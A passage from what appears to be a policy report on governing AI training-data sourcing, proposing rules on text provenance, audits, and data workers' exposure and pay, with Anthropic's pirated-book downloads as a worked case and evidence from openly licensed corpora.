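| Who decides | The leaders who already rule on weapons and cyber attacks | A data officer who must approve each training run | A different officer for each part, under one board committee |
| Evidence | Capability tests, plus purchase and pay records | Purchase and pay records | Separate evidence for each part |
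| Main cost | Senior leaders' time | A new office, and some delays to training | The same, plus coordination |
| Likely failure | Leaders approve data without looking closely | Senior management overrules the officer | The company takes one part seriously and neglects the other |

Adding data-sourcing harms to the framework as new risk areas would be quickest, because the company already has a committee and a reporting channel. But OpenAI and Meta would have to exempt these areas from their own criteria for choosing risks, since copying books does not depend on frontier AI. The committee would also have less time to review weapons risks.

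A separate policy would avoid both problems, but only if the data officer had as much power to stop a training run as the safety committee has to stop a release. Stopping a run at the last minute is expensive because the company may already have reserved the computers, so the officer would need to see the data months earlier. The officer would also need control over purchases and downloads, because control over training alone would not have covered the pirated books that Anthropic kept after deciding not to train on them.

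Under an umbrella policy, an engineer could report a pirated download and a skipped weapons test through the same channel. But a company might give the parts unequal weight or adopt only one, as xAI did with the separate chapters of the EU's code.

The separate policy looks like the best of the three if the officer reports to the board, because one person would then be responsible for the data and have no other launch decisions to make. An umbrella policy would work equally well if its data section gave someone the same power.

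### Checking before there is a model

Capability tests come too late to affect how a company obtains its data, so a check on data sourcing has to rely on facts available beforehand: where the text came from, on what terms the company may use it, how much workers will earn, and what they will have to read. The trigger for this check should therefore not depend on a model's abilities or on how much computing power the company plans to use.

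Developers would also run such a check much more often than their models cross a capability threshold. Suppose a developer adds 400 datasets in a year, and 380 of them come with standard contracts that a junior reviewer can approve. The officer would then have to decide on only the other 20. Without some such division, the officer would either delay everything or stop reading the files.

### A sample rule on the source of text

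- *Trigger*: an employee or contractor proposes to download, buy, scan or accept a collection of text, whether or not the company plans to train on it.
- *Measure*: the share of files for which the company has recorded the source, the date, and its legal basis for keeping and using the copy, such as a purchase, a licence or an expired copyright.
- *Duty*: nobody obtains text from a source that the company knows or should suspect to be pirated. Staff keep unrecorded files out of training and delete them within 90 days, unless the law requires the company to preserve them. The same duty covers collections the company already holds.
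- *Outside check*: once a year, an independent auditor compares the records with the company's storage and download logs, traces a random sample of files to their source, and publishes the result.

The auditor could check a random sample instead of reading every file. If 1% of the files had no valid source, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95.

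A rule like this could fail by requiring too much. California's legislature has considered a bill, AB 412, that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody can comply because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. His objection is strong for web pages, since one page may combine text, photographs and quotations with different owners. The sample rule requires less than the bill, because for a web page the company would record only the address, the date, the legal exception it relies on, and whether the site allowed crawling.

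The records can also be wrong. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model, describes two such problems. The developers had ruled out training on answers written by leading companies' models, but an audit found such text in two places. One of their datasets also had a licence that allowed commercial use, although the licence of the older dataset it was built from did not.

### Anthropic's library under the sample rule

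The fair use order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives enough detail to test the rule. One of Anthropic's co-founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in January or February 2021, and at least five million books from LibGen that June. He knew that both collections were pirated. Anthropic downloaded at least two million more books from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022.

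The rule would have forbidden all three downloads, but probably no one would have enforced it. A founder made the first download when Anthropic was only weeks old, and the court quotes the chief executive as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. A data officer who reported to the founders could hardly have refused them.

The downloads also came before Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. If that framework had included the rule, only its duty on existing collections could have made a difference. For legal reasons, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, but it kept them. The rule would have required Anthropic to delete them, which would have ended the storage without undoing the copying or Anthropic's liability for it.

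The sample rule would not have stopped Anthropic from buying and scanning print books, because it accepts a purchase as a legal basis. In spring 2024 Anthropic asked major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and then spent many millions of dollars on print copies. A stricter rule that required permission to train would also have blocked the scanned books.

The law does not yet settle which version a company needs. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds the Third Circuit's treatment of training licences hard to reconcile with Judge Alsup's view that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for such licences. A company that recorded which books it had bought and which it had also licensed for training could at least respond quickly if the law changed.

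Better records would have helped the court too. Anthropic resisted disclosing which copies it had trained on and withdrew a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training data. It could have kept a register without much trouble, because it had downloaded catalogues of titles and authors along with two of the pirated collections. A register would not help novelists who lose readers to AI-generated books, though.

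### Can developers manage with permitted text?

The best evidence that they can, at least for small models, comes from *The Common Pile v0.1*, by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025). They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. All of it is either in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose.

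They then trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The first was trained on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and amount of training on more than half of the tests. It did well on factual knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense. The second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 7B.

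These comparisons are fair, but they favor Comma because the rival models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, beat Comma on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the longer Comma run used. Kandpal and colleagues reached two trillion tokens only by repeating text, some of it up to 16 times, so good openly licensed text seems to be scarce.

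The researchers also have doubts about the licences. People sometimes repost a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which the researchers call "license laundering". They left out several sources for this reason and checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand, but they warn that some mislabelled text may remain. Authors who chose an open licence years ago may also not have had AI training in mind.

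Apertus, a Swiss project, is larger but uses a weaker standard of permission. Its models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Most of the text comes from web pages. The team checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including pages collected years before the block. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

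The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 65.2%, below the 71.9% scored by OLMo 2 32B, a smaller model with public training data. The opt-outs may explain little of this gap. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found no significant loss of performance from respecting opt-outs, though only in models small enough for a university to train.

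Hernández-Cano and colleagues treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, though a site owner who has not opted out has not necessarily agreed. Apertus therefore shows that a developer can honour refusals at a large scale, but not that text whose owners agreed to its use would be enough to train on.

Newer collections add to the supply, mostly in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) presents about 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers about 523 billion tokens of Dutch, English, German, Danish and code, less than 4% of what Apertus used. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that small models trained on mostly permissive text beat models trained on one well-known web dataset and came close to those trained on another. It achieves these results partly by adding synthetic data and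 sources its creators judge to be low-risk, so it too relies on some legal judgement.

Detailed record-keeping also looks feasible. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes a promise to publish a list of every source used to train the model, Soofi S, and how much text each contributed. The developers include a commercially licensed collection without releasing its text, so a developer can account for licensed material and still keep it private.

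Cost is harder to judge. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate that paying people to write the training text for 64 models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, or about $150 for a novel. But a developer that needs one lawful copy of an existing novel can buy it for far less than it would cost to have it written again. Licensing text for training is a separate cost. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list kept by a group that represents copyright owners, shows that many such deals exist but does not establish what licences for a whole training set would cost.

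### Certifying licensed data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, already offers an outside check on where training data comes from. Under its *Licensed Model Certification*, a developer may train only on data that it owns or has licensed, that is in the public domain, or that is under a suitable open licence. The developer must also investigate its data suppliers and keep records of the data it used for each model. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission and repeats the evaluation every year. It charges at most $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

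Few companies that make language models have been certified by Fairly Trained. It launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies, which made images, music and singing voices. An undated list from Fairly Trained, which may be incomplete, has 13 names, nearly all in music or audio. The only language model on it is KL3M, whose training data consists almost entirely of government documents. Kandpal and colleagues trained one small model on KL3M's data and another on their own dataset, and the KL3M-trained model did worse on every benchmark.

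The low uptake is not surprising, because Fairly Trained refuses to certify models that rely on fair use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on it in court. A certificate that allowed training on bought books might attract more developers but would mean less to authors. The existing certificate is also limited, because Fairly Trained accepts a record label's licence as consent even if the musician was never asked, and its requirements do not mention data workers.

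Large developers have been slow to accept even lighter checks. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five of the training-data summaries that the EU requires. They gave Apertus the top grade throughout. In March 2026 they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although those companies have far more staff to write one.

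### A sample rule on data work

The second rule would apply to each batch of data work a developer proposes, whether its own staff or a supplier's would do it. The developer would first run a pilot on a small sample, as the Partnership on AI advises, to find out how long each task takes and how much of the material is disturbing.

It would then measure two things for each worker: minutes per day spent on disturbing material, and total pay divided by total hours, including training, waiting and rejected tasks. If the plan exceeded 60 minutes a day, or if pay fell below a local living wage, the developer could not release the batch until it had changed the terms. If a breach were discovered later, the developer would stop the work, make up the missing pay, and keep paying the workers during the stoppage. It could not train on the batch until it had paid them. An auditor would check payslips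 and task logs and interview workers whom the supplier had not chosen, much as Fairwork does.

The 60-minute limit is a placeholder, and a real one would need medical evidence. A limit would also expose more people to the material. In the Sama case, about three dozen people labelled disturbing text in nine-hour shifts. If all of that text counted towards the limit, OpenAI would have needed nine times as many people, or more than 300, to finish at the same speed. Each would have read much less, but whether that reduces the total injury depends on how harm grows with exposure, which the interview studies of data workers cannot establish. A developer might do better to reduce the amount of material first, for example by removing duplicates.

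The pay rule could also fail if a supplier recorded fewer hours than people worked, or dropped slow workers to raise average pay. The auditor would therefore need to speak to former workers as well as current ones.

There is no good estimate of what better labour standards would cost AI developers. Annotation pay ranges from about $1 to $50 an hour, according to figures cited by Kandpal and Raffel, and developers rarely disclose how many hours they buy. Grand View Research put the whole data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024, which allows a rough calculation. Even if all of that had gone to wages, raising everyone's pay by half would have cost $1.9 billion, shared among all the industry's customers. The market has probably grown since then, and the sum leaves out counselling, audits and slower work. The cost can be modest for a single project. An extra $3 an hour for 36 labellers who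 each work 2,000 hours a year comes to $216,000.
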